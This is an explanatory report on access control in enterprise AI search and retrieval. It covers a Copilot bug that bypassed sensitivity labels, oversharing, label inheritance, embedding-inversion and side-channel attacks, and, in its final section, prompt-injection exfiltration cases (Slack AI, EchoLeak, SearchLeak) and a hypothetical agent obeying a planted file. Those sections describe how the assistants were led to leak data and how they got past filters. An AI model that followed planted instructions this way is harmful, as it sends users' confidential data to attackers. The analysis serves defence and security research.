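The 3 February alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator skimming the alerts would not have learned from this wording that a security policy had stopped working, which may be why so few people noticed the alert.

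Microsoft did not explain why the code treated those two folders differently. Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report and noted that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious one to test. An agency could run such a test by keeping a labelled dummy message in every folder and asking the assistant about each one daily.

### How far it reached

Microsoft did not say how many customers were affected. Its advisory appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service (NHS), suggesting that the NHS was affected. According to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*, the NHS told the BBC that the emails had stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

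The NHS's *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) told staff that Copilot could use everything they had permission to view except items labelled "Official Sensitive", and that they should always put this label on sensitive information. If the bug did reach the NHS, staff who followed this instruction had less protection than they thought.

US government customers could also have had the faulty software, but there is no public confirmation either way. Microsoft (2025) listed Copilot Chat as launched by 6 January 2026 in GCC High, a separate Microsoft cloud for agencies and contractors with sensitive unclassified data. That was two weeks before the earliest date for the bug. The wider Microsoft 365 Copilot had arrived there in December, according to *Continuing our momentum*, a post on Microsoft's public-sector blog (elisabeth_jones, 2026). Microsoft's statement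 about the fix mentioned only "enterprise customers".

Whether these clouds had the email rule in January also matters, because customers without it had no exclusion that could fail. The clouds had Copilot DLP controls by July, when Microsoft gave GCC High and Defense Department customers a standard message for blocked content.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told The Stack that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because the users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft also said its data protection policies "remained intact". That is hard to reconcile with a policy that had no effect on two folders, unless Microsoft meant only that customers' settings had not changed.

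TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the user's clearance was never in question, and that the customers had not authorised the AI to process the emails. One practical reason to keep a person's own mail away from a model is that the person may unknowingly share what it retrieves. Suppose Chen asks Copilot for a weekly status note, and it includes a line from a confidential draft email. Chen doesn't recognise the source and pastes the note into a message to Reyes. Reyes has then read part of a forbidden email, although nobody opened it without permission.

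The summaries are also new copies of the emails' content. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft encrypts and stores prompts, responses and citations, which customers' administrators can search. Microsoft says it does not train models on them. Its statement did not cover what happened to the stored summaries, or whether the administrators who could search them were entitled to read the emails. The Stack asked whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries inside them, but Microsoft did not answer.

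The reply would be even weaker for classified information. If Chen writes about BRAVO and the assistant is not approved for BRAVO, the assistant's processing is itself a spill, even if only Chen ever sees the summary.

### Three separate controls

The incident is easier to follow if reading, processing and labelling are kept apart:

| Control | What it decides | How Copilot applies it | During the incident |
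|---|---|---|---|
| User's permission to read | Whether Chen may open an email | It searches with Chen's own permissions | Worked, according to Microsoft |
| Model's permission to process | Whether the email's text may go into the prompt | A DLP rule names the excluded labels | Failed for two folders |
| Label on the output | What restrictions apply to the text the model writes | New files inherit a label from their sources | Did not yet cover all generated files |

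The second control corresponds to the application's own level and compartments, La and Ca, in the access condition for the document store. The bug in effect cleared Copilot for every label on emails in Sent Items and Drafts.

A label alone does not provide the second control. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be marked Highly Confidential even though no Copilot rule checks for that label. Administrators should also check the usage rights the label grants, because a label can restrict Copilot through encryption too.

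According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, even a working DLP rule did not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. DLP also could not scan files that users uploaded into a prompt, and policy changes could take up to four hours to take effect. The date limit would be serious for an agency, because its most sensitive correspondence may be years old.

The rule also applied only to files in Microsoft's online storage, because the software used a file's online address to look up its label. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes a change that lets Office programs supply the label directly, extending the block to files on a user's own computer.

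Copilot can reveal that a document exists even when it is blocked from using the text. Office365ITPros tested the repaired rule with a confidential email about a fictional "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft confirms in its documentation that blocked items can still appear among the citations, although it had earlier said that the control could stop Copilot from "even mentioning" such files. Such a citation would be acceptable for a file that users are allowed to discover, but not for one exempt from discovery.

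### Oversharing

In CW1226324, the users' permissions were correct, but the software did not apply a further restriction. Oversharing is instead a fault in the permissions themselves, which let more people open a file than need it, even though Copilot applies them correctly.

Oversharing usually happens for convenience. Someone shares a site with the whole company, creates a public link, or adds a group whose membership nobody has reviewed for years. Before AI search, an employee had to know where an overshared file was or spend hours looking for it. Copilot can find it in response to a question about something else. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot.

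Estimates of how much data is overshared are uncertain because they tend to come from companies that sell a remedy. *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, a blog post by the vendor Bastion, cites another vendor, Concentric AI, as finding that 16 percent of business-critical data is overshared, or about 802,000 files per organisation. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells controls for AI agents, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no number. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that the problem is probably common.

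In a government agency, an overshared classified file is a violation even if nobody reads it, because the opportunity to read it counts as access. Search makes it much more likely that someone will read the file. It also makes the bad permissions easier to find and correct, if the agency looks for them before its staff come across the files.

In guidance from November 2026, Microsoft recommends setting permissions correctly before AI agents use the content. Microsoft announced tools that let an administrator request a list of overshared sites, ranked by priority. Customers can also hide a whole site from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. This is a quick remedy, but it doesn't change the permissions, so anyone who could open the files before still can.

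A DLP rule based on labels will not catch an overshared file that nobody labelled. Microsoft plans to address part of this problem with a new control, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The control would keep unlabelled items that have already been classified as sensitive out of answers from Copilot Cowork, a newer Copilot product. Microsoft estimated a release in January 2027. The control would still miss any sensitive items that the earlier classification had missed.

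### Labels on what Copilot writes

On 1 July 2026 Microsoft released a change to the third control. When Copilot generates a file, it now applies the highest sensitivity label among the data it used and notifies the user if it cannot apply one, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026). Before that, users had to remember to label such files themselves, although Copilot in Word had been passing on labels since early 2024.

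Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested the new behaviour with invented documents about a company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn a Highly Confidential conversation into a Word report, without using the label menu, and the report was labelled Highly Confidential. Kusenberg cautions that Copilot's sentence about the classification proves nothing, because a model wrote it. He relied on the label displayed in Word, which is stored with the file and readable by other security software.

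One successful test does not show that every kind of output inherits a label. In October, audio summaries saved to OneDrive got the strictest label among their sources, but those left in a Copilot notebook had no label, according to WindowsForum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

"Highest" also assumes that labels form a single ladder. Microsoft's do, because administrators give each label a priority. Compartments do not: neither ALPHA nor BRAVO is higher, so a report that Chen generates from D2 and D3 needs both. For n sources, the inherited label should be:

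**L = max(L1, …, Ln) and C = C1 ∪ … ∪ Cn**

The symbol ∪ combines the sets of compartments. Information-flow control applies rules of this kind at every step of a computation.

Inheritance can make the label too high, for instance when Copilot takes a single harmless date from a Highly Confidential file, though this at least errs on the side of caution. It can also make the label too low, because even the full formula never gives a level above the highest source's.

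### Classification by compilation

Suppose an agency's store contains three unclassified documents about a radar station:

| Document | Fact |
|---|---|
| Notice from the power company | The station will have no mains electricity from 3 to 7 March |
| Repair order | The station's backup generator will be away until 20 March |
| Exercise calendar | The region's only mobile radar will be abroad until 15 March |

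A reader who has only two of these facts cannot tell that the region will lose its radar, because the mains, the generator or the mobile unit might still provide cover. All three together show that the region will have no radar cover from 3 to 7 March. Suppose the agency's classification guide makes gaps in radar coverage Secret.

An employee with no clearance asks the search tool what maintenance is planned for March. The retrieval filter passes three Unclassified documents, and no DLP rule excludes them. The model's answer adds that the region will have no radar for five days. That sentence is Secret, but it is labelled Unclassified because it inherits the highest label among its sources.

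Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that itself meets the standards for classification. A collection's size alone therefore does not make it classified. The Pentagon applies the same reasoning to items classified at a lower level, so several Secret facts can together be Top Secret.

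A retrieval system can detect a combination that officials have already identified. The agency would tag the three chunks as parts of one restricted set, and the software would check whether all three were about to enter a prompt. If so, it could mark the answer Secret or hold it for review. It would also need a record of the employee's earlier questions, because the employee could ask about the electricity on Monday, the generator on Tuesday and the mobile radar on Wednesday.

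Even with that memory, the system would miss two colleagues who each asked for part of the set and compared notes, or someone who had read the power company's notice in a local newspaper and needed only the other two facts. Refusing the last fact would also withhold information from the exercise calendar, an ordinary document that people need for their work, and an unexplained refusal would give users reason to suspect that the fact completes something important.

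Combinations that nobody has identified are much harder to handle. A store of a million chunks contains about 170 million billion possible sets of three, far too many to review in advance. A ten-chunk prompt contains only 120, so checking each answer as the system produces it is more practical. A second model could check the draft answer for any statement that the classification guide protects. It might well catch the sentence about the five-day gap, but it would be less likely to catch an answer that listed the three facts and left the reader to connect them.

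The checking model would need access to the guide, which may be classified and so unavailable on the unclassified network where the employee asked the question. If no guide covers the connection, the software can at most flag the answer for an original classification authority, who would have to decide whether it is classified before the employee sees it.

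## Building access rules into the embeddings: what a 2026 security test found

An ordinary retrieval filter checks a label stored beside each embedding. Some researchers have instead built the access rule into the embedding itself, so that a search for Reyes ranks BRAVO passages last without checking any labels. In November, *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three such designs on public medical data. All three kept forbidden passages out of the results, but none protected the stored embeddings from an attacker with inside help.

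Even a system that never returns a forbidden document can reveal that the document exists. Most of the evidence for this also comes from laboratories, although one team demonstrated a leak on live commercial services in 2017.

### Rotations and anchors

These designs are meant for an agency that trusts its own server but not the company that hosts its database. The server holds a secret key for each policy, meaning a set of documents with the same access rule, such as everything labelled Top Secret BRAVO. It transforms each document's embedding with its policy's key before storing it. When Chen asks a question, the server transforms the question's embedding with the key for a policy that Chen satisfies, and the database runs an ordinary similarity search.

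One such transformation is a rotation, which changes an embedding's direction but preserves lengths and angles. If the server rotates the embeddings of a question and a passage with the same key, their cosine similarity stays the same. If it uses different keys, they point in nearly unrelated directions, and their similarity is usually within about 1/√d of zero, where d is the number of values in each embedding. For 384 values, that is about 0.05.

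Rotation alone makes separation likely but not certain, because a poorly matching ALPHA passage could still score below a BRAVO passage. To guarantee separation, the server appends an anchor to each embedding. An anchor is a set of extra numbers that is the same for everything under one policy and at right angles to every other policy's anchor. It needs at least as many numbers as there are policies, so a store with thousands of different labels would need anchors longer than many embeddings.

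### Deriving the isolation condition

Let q and v be the embeddings of a question and a passage, each of length 1, and let M be the length of the anchor. If both fall under the same policy, the rotation preserves q · v and the matching anchors add M². If the policies differ, the anchors add nothing, leaving only s, the similarity of the two rotated embeddings. With its anchor, each embedding has a squared length of 1 + M², so the cosine similarities are:

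**Same policy: (q · v + M²) / (1 + M²)**

**Different policies: s / (1 + M²)**

Both q · v and s lie between −1 and 1. In the worst case, the permitted passage is as unlike the question as possible (q · v = −1) and the forbidden one matches perfectly (s = 1). The permitted passage still ranks higher if M² − 1 > 1, which gives:

**M² > 2**

Suppose M² is 3 and both policies use the same rotation. Reyes's question has a similarity of 0.3 to D2 and 0.9 to D3. With the anchors, D2 scores (0.3 + 3) / 4, or 0.825, and D3 scores 0.9 / 4, or 0.225.

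The condition guarantees that permitted chunks rank above forbidden ones, but it does not exclude the forbidden ones. If a policy covers only three chunks and the system fetches ten, the other seven will be forbidden. Nouyep and colleagues gave each policy 400 documents, so this could not happen in their test, but small compartments are common in government. A minimum score would solve the problem. When M² is 3, permitted chunks never score below 0.5 and forbidden ones never score above 0.25, so the system could discard everything below 0.4.

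A very large M causes a different problem. One design's published code used an anchor value of a billion, which was intended for a database that measures distance. With cosine similarity, the differences between passages became too small for the computer to represent, and recall fell to 0.02. Forbidden passages still didn't appear in the results, so testing security alone would not have revealed the failure.

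### What the designs protected

Nouyep and colleagues ran the original developers' code for three designs:

- Trans-RAG, which Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Trans-RAG*, built for organisations that search one another's files. It combines rotation with secret reordering, noise and a function that slightly bends the values.
- An anchor design by Thuillier and colleagues, which uses one rotation for every policy and a different anchor for each.
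- DCPE, a form of encryption that approximately preserves which embeddings are closer together, in software from the company IronCore Labs.

They also combined Trans-RAG with the anchor design. The three encoders (the models that produce embeddings) were MiniLM (384 values per embedding), MPNet (768) and GTE-large (1,024).

The isolation test used 360 questions and 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. The query violation rate is the share of questions with at least one unauthorised result in the top ten. The unauthorised chunk rate is the share of returned chunks that are unauthorised. Without protection, these rates were 100 percent and about 86 percent. Random selection from nine equal groups would give a chunk rate of 89 percent, so the ordinary search did little better than chance at avoiding unauthorised documents. Each design reduced both rates to zero in all three runs. Recall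 matched that of a filter that removed unauthorised documents before ranking.

In the other three tests, the researchers checked whether an attacker could recover the original embeddings, forge a question under a forbidden policy, or tell which stored embeddings shared a policy. They considered two attackers. A curious cloud provider sees only the transformed embeddings. A curious user also has some original embeddings matched with their transformed versions, and uses these pairs to estimate the transformation. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the estimate reproduced at least 80 percent of the correct top ten results.

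| Design | Pairs to recover embeddings (384 / 768 / 1,024 values) | Pairs to forge questions (384 / 768 / 1,024 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |
| Anchor design | 300 / 200 / 300 | 300 / 200 / 300 |
| DCPE | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG with anchors | 200 / 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 |

The researchers increased the number of pairs in steps of 100 or more, so small differences in the table mean little. The same method needed 300 pairs even on unprotected MiniLM embeddings, where there was no secret to learn, so the transformations added almost nothing to the number of pairs needed for recovery. Combining two designs did not make recovery harder. Longer embeddings did not either, probably because most of the variation in each encoder's output lay in relatively few directions.

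Forging a question took more pairs when each policy had its own secret transformation, because the forged question had to match real documents under that policy. The anchor design uses the same rotation for every policy, so Reyes could learn the rotation from ALPHA pairs and would then need only one BRAVO pair to find BRAVO's anchor.

The cloud provider could see which embeddings belonged together without having any pairs. The researchers sorted the stored embeddings into clusters by position and compared the clusters with the real policies, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The designs scored between 0.97 and 1.00, while unprotected embeddings scored about 0.001. An ordinary index with readable labels would also show the provider which chunks share a compartment, so the designs are no worse in this respect. But a provider that watched a new cluster appear and grow could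 infer that a new programme had started.

Liu, Peng and colleagues had argued that recovering an embedding from Trans-RAG without its key is computationally infeasible. They assumed an attacker who sees transformed embeddings but has no matched pairs. An attacker with pairs needs only a good approximation of what the key does, not the key itself. A simple linear estimate probably worked because rotation and reordering are linear and, at the published setting, the bending function barely changes small values.

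### How much help the attacker needs

The recovery and forgery attacks rest on strong assumptions. Both require the user to obtain hundreds of pairs for a forbidden policy, which Nouyep and colleagues assume happens through collusion with the cloud provider. The forgery attack also requires the user to bypass the trusted server and send the forged question straight to the database. The researchers present their results as a measure of how much protection remains after such a breach, and do not predict that one will occur.

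Because the encoder is public, anyone with the text of a BRAVO chunk can compute its original embedding, which is half of each pair. Someone who had copied a few long BRAVO reports could do this for hundreds of chunks, but would still need a copy of the index and a way to match its entries to the text. An accomplice at the hosting company could supply both. A successful attack would reveal the embeddings of BRAVO reports that the attacker had never seen.

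Nouyep and colleagues suggest two measures, neither of which they tested. The first is for the trusted server to authenticate each transformed question so that the database can reject forgeries. The second is to change the keys periodically so that old pairs become useless against the new index. Changing the keys means transforming the whole store again, and it does not protect an old copy that someone has already stolen.

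An agency could use the transformation as an extra layer, but it would still need accurate labels and a reliable check of the user's identity, because the server relies on both to choose the right key.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who recovers embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the text behind them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this in November using vec2text. In this method, one model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker then embeds the guess, and another model corrects it using the difference between the two embeddings, for up to five rounds.

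The researchers tried 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows how many the method reconstructed exactly, ignoring capital letters and some spacing:

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
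| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Repetitive phrasing may have made the health instructions easier to recover. The texts were about a sentence long, while a RAG chunk may run to several paragraphs, so exact recovery of a whole chunk is probably much rarer. An intelligence service would not need an exact copy, though, if the reconstruction named the factory's supplier. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the reconstructions kept names and numbers intact.

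Specialised language may also give some protection. Liu and colleagues describe a test on clinical notes in which a standard vec2text model recovered almost nothing, even from unprotected embeddings. They attribute this to the weakness of the model, which might recover more after training on similar notes. According to Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte's *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), some newer attacks need no training. They require only the stolen embedding and the ability to run the encoder on text the attacker chooses.

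Nouyep and colleagues did not try to turn their recovered embeddings into text, and they used different encoders from Elaasar and Lopes, so multiplying the two sets of results would not give a valid success rate for the whole attack. Noise in the recovered embeddings might lower that rate. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) found that reconstruction failed when an encoder pooled every four tokens and then added noise. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to remove such noise before reconstruction.

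### Testing whether a document is in the store

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether the store contains a particular document. Larooij (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification*, lists several ways to do this through a RAG system's answers. The attacker can ask outright, remove words from a passage and ask the system to fill them in, or ask questions so specific that only the target document could answer them. Mu and colleagues explain that these attacks work because answers tend to be more accurate and consistent when the system has retrieved the document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents an attack that needs only five questions.

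A filter that removes D3 before the model runs defeats these attacks, but D3 may already have affected relevance scores or response times.

Keyword search engines often give rare words more weight than common ones. They may count a word's occurrences across the whole index, including documents that the user cannot read. A simple form of the weight, for an index of N documents of which n contain the word, is:

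**weight = 1 + log(N / (n + 1))**

Suppose Reyes suspects that a secret programme has the codename GRANITE LARK, which the index treats as one term. Reyes adds two short documents to a store of a million, one containing the codename and the other a random string, and then searches for each. The random string appears only in Reyes's document, so its weight is 14.1 with natural logarithms. If the codename also appears in nine BRAVO documents, its weight is 12.4. Reyes can infer from the lower score that the codename is in use, although the search returns only Reyes's own document.

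*Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) showed that this worked on real services, including GitHub, where programmers store code. GitHub divided its index into many parts, and the researchers took 104 hours to place a document in each of 191 of them. They estimated that they could then test a million possible words across those 191 parts in about a day.

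More recent attacks do not require the attacker to guess the whole word. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) used search-as-you-type features in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch to recover hidden words one letter at a time. With 100 hidden documents, they recovered every indexed word and every indexed sequence of up to four words in about an hour. The attack took nearly six million queries, which monitoring should detect.

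Cosine similarity depends only on the question and the passage, so a search that uses embeddings alone does not have this particular leak. But many RAG systems also use keyword search because embeddings can be poor at matching codenames and serial numbers.

### Response times and refusals

Espiritu and Cash also studied PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For some queries, it filters after searching, so a query that matches a hidden record takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. An attacker can find a hidden nine-digit number in about 30 steps by asking about a range of values and repeatedly halving it. In a test with a million patient records, the researchers recovered 99.99 percent of the social security numbers in about two and a half hours.

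If a search tool kept the dates of reports in such a database and let users filter by date, Reyes could find the exact date of a hidden report within a ten-year range with about 12 correct tests. This would be easier on a search results page than through a chatbot, because the time a model takes to write an answer varies by far more than the delay Reyes is trying to measure.

Reyes can also learn from the wording of a refusal, without measuring anything. If the system tells him it found nothing about an invented codename but cannot discuss GRANITE LARK, he learns that GRANITE LARK is real, as with Copilot's reply about "Project Bunny".

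Such a hint might suggest an unannounced merger at a company, but at an intelligence agency the programme's existence may itself be classified. Confirming it to Reyes can then be a spill even if Reyes learns nothing else. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when that fact is classified. This protects the secret only if agencies give the same answer when they have no records. Likewise, a RAG system's replies, source counts and response times should not depend on whether a file exempt from discovery exists.

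### Countermeasures and their costs

Separate indexes prevent most of these leaks between users. If Reyes's search never opens the BRAVO index, BRAVO documents cannot change the word counts it uses or its response time. Wang and colleagues explain that service operators prefer shared indexes because each index has overhead and counts from more documents can improve the ranking. Separate indexes still reveal a compartment to the people who run the servers, who can see that another index exists and how fast it grows.

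An agency that keeps a shared index can take word counts from public text instead, as Wang and colleagues propose. Hidden documents then don't affect the weights, but ranking may be worse for specialised terms that are rare in public text and common in the agency's files.

To stop the timing leak, Espiritu and Cash reorganised the database's index so that a query searched only records from the user's own clinic, and rewrote the access rule to match. The attacker then did no better than guessing. Neither change worked alone. The method suits only rules simple enough to build into an index, and it slows searches for users who are allowed to see everything.

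Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output depends very little on any one document. For every possible output, it requires that:

**P(output if D3 is in the store) ≤ e^ε × P(output if D3 is not in the store)**

The same limit applies when the two cases are swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise. If ε is 0.1, D3 can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost no privacy.

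The values of ε add up over repeated questions, so 100 questions at 0.1 each bring the total to 10. They also add up over documents, so if a programme has 100 documents and a system protects each at 0.1, the programme's existence gets only the weaker protection of ε = 10. Differential privacy is therefore much better at hiding one report than at hiding a compartment.

The noise can also make the answers much worse. Liu and colleagues cite a system that added noise to the model's choice of words, and the measured quality of its text collapsed when ε was between 0.01 and 0.05. Larooij proposes adding noise to retrieval only when the system asks a clarifying question, where factual precision matters less. This might suit a public records office helping someone narrow a request, but nobody has tested it there.

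Encryption can protect the index from its host without relying on secret rotations. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches encrypted embeddings without decrypting them on the cloud server. On 100,000 items, its faster mode took under 1.3 seconds per search with 72 percent recall, and a more accurate mode took about 7.9 seconds with 74 percent recall. An analyst could tolerate the delay more easily than the missing results. The encryption also doesn't separate Reyes's access from Chen's, so the agency would still have to decide which passages each of them may decrypt.

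## Planted instructions in retrieved files: Slack AI, EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Even if a search system identifies Reyes correctly, has accurate labels and keeps every BRAVO chunk out of Reyes's results, BRAVO material can still reach Reyes through Chen. This can happen through indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in a file that Chen's search retrieves. Security companies have demonstrated such attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and AI developers publish figures on how often their models follow planted instructions. This evidence all comes from commercial products and laboratory tests, and there is no public report of such an attack on a classified network.

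### How a correct filter lets BRAVO material out

Suppose whoever wrote D4, the Secret file from outside the agency, hid instructions in it. Chen asks an AI agent, which can search the store and save files, to summarise recent shipments for a workspace that everyone in ALPHA can open.

1. The agent searches with Chen's permissions and gets passages from D2 and D4, both of which Chen may read.
2. The passage from D4 tells the model to find out who supplies a certain factory and to mention it in the summary.
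3. The model runs another search. The store checks Chen's permissions again and returns D3, which Chen may also read.
4. The model adds the supplier's name to the summary and saves it in the workspace.
5. Reyes, who has ALPHA but not BRAVO, opens the summary.

The filter worked correctly, but step 4 violates the access rules by sending BRAVO information to a place that people without BRAVO access can open. The filter in "Securing the Agent" stopped every injection probe, but those probes asked for documents the user was not allowed to read.

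Need-to-know could in principle block step 3, since a summary of shipments does not require D3. But an agency would probably use a list of Chen's projects as a stand-in for N, and that list stays the same whatever Chen asks the agent to do. The agency could instead give the agent narrower permissions for each task, such as access to only ALPHA documents when it writes for the ALPHA workspace. D3 would then fail the check. This would not help when Chen needs BRAVO material to judge what an ALPHA report can safely include.

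### Getting a planted file retrieved

The attack works only if the search retrieves the planted file, the model follows the instructions, and some of the output reaches an unauthorised reader. For a single question, the probability is:

**P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(reaches the reader, if followed)**

Suppose the search retrieves D4 for 20 percent of Chen's questions, the model follows the instructions 2 percent of the time, and half of the resulting answers go somewhere that Reyes can see. The chance of a leak is then 0.2 percent per question. The chance of at least one leak over 500 questions is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63 percent, if the questions are independent. They probably are not, because a model that ignores the instructions once is likely to ignore them again. Still, the file stays in the store, so its author doesn't have to do anything more for the attack to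 continue. Because the three probabilities are multiplied, an agency can stop the attack by reliably reducing any one of them to zero.

Retrieval is probably the hardest of the three to prevent. Researchers have studied it mainly as "data poisoning", in which an attacker adds text to a store to make the system give false answers. It is the largest topic in the literature that Mu and colleagues reviewed, at 28.4 percent. They explain that a poisoned text must be similar enough to the expected question to rank among the top results, and persuasive enough to change the answer. The attacker needs no access to the model itself, and a small amount of text can be enough.

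In their survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) say that earlier attacks such as PoisonedRAG and BadRAG advanced the understanding of retrieval poisoning. They also point to a later step, in which the system decides what fits into the prompt. Because the prompt has limited space, a planted passage can also push out a genuine one. Chen might get a summary that includes the supplier's name but leaves out a shipment.

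A large store gives less protection against planted text than one might expect. If the system retrieves ten chunks, a planted chunk has to rank in the top ten, however many chunks the store holds. Most chunks in a large store are about other subjects and don't compete with it. The Slack AI demonstration needed only one planted message, and the Copilot demonstration needed only one email.

Planted files can also reach many people. D4 has no compartments, so searches by people in every compartment can retrieve it. An attacker who wants BRAVO material therefore doesn't need to plant a file in BRAVO.

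### Slack AI: a message in a public channel

Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Slack AI answers employees' questions from their messages. The software developer Willison (2024) described it as a RAG-style search over public data and the private data each user can reach. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the security company PromptArmor describes an attack that it reported to Slack on 14 August 2024.

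The attacker posted instructions in a public channel that had no other members. The victim had stored a password-like key in a private channel, which the attacker could not open, and later asked Slack AI for the key. The search retrieved both the key and the attacker's message. The model followed the instructions in the message and displayed a false error notice with a link that contained the key. If the victim clicked the link, the key went to the attacker's server.

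Slack's permissions worked as intended. All employees can search public channels, including ones they have not joined, and the victim was entitled to see the key. When Slack first rejected the report on 19 August, it told PromptArmor that searching public messages was "intended behavior". This was true of the attacker's message but did not address what the model did with the private message.

PromptArmor published its account the next day, and Slack released a patch within hours. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that the attack required an existing account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data. Slack did not explain what the patch changed.

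The demonstration covered only messages. Slack AI began using uploaded files on the day PromptArmor reported the problem, after PromptArmor had finished testing. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that a planted file would work too, which would make the attack possible for people without a Slack account, but it did not test this.

The sources listed with Slack AI's answer did not help the victim, because they included the private channel but not the attacker's message. In another of PromptArmor's tests, Slack AI did cite the planted text. An investigator should therefore rely on the search system's log of retrieved chunks, which would include the planted one whether or not the answer cited it.

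### EchoLeak: an incoming email

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, required neither an account for the attacker nor a click from the victim, whereas the Slack attack required both. Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is the fullest academic description of the attack.

The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email to an employee of the target organisation. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal business, its search could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The email's instructions led the model to put details from those files into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. In this case, data that only the employee and authorised colleagues should have seen crossed the boundary between the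 organisation and the internet.

The attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, so the attacker used an approved Microsoft service that would fetch the outside address.

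Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. It had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production AI system, but PromptArmor had extracted a private key from Slack AI ten months earlier. EchoLeak was new because the victim did not have to click on anything. In both cases, the data went to researchers who were testing the product.

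According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. An agency could similarly bar D4 from any prompt that contains compartmented material. Chen would then have to compare D4 with BRAVO reports without the agent's help.

### SearchLeak: instructions in a link

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026, differs from the other two attacks because the attacker put the instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, not in the document store. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that clicking the link opened Copilot's enterprise search and ran the instructions as though the user had typed them. The search covered everything the user could open, including email, calendars and shared files.

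Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak sent data out in the address of an image, through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Any check on a model's output has to finish before the output is displayed or sent. An agency that streams answers to the screen while a second program checks them for BRAVO material would have the same problem.

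Varonis lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the information at risk, but its demonstration extracted only the subject line of an email. That is enough to steal a login code, and a secret programme's codename would also fit in most subject lines.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, though it scored a medium 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak scored 9.3. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and said there was no evidence of malicious use.

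Varonis had already used the same one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026. The technique still worked on the enterprise version months later. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw Varonis found, which involved a crafted link; Microsoft patched that one in August. Microsoft seems to have blocked specific attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

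### What changes on an isolated network

All three attacks sent the data to a server on the internet. A classified network with no internet connection would stop them in that form, because the server in the link or image address would be unreachable. This protection is substantial and does not depend on the model or on anyone recognising the planted text.

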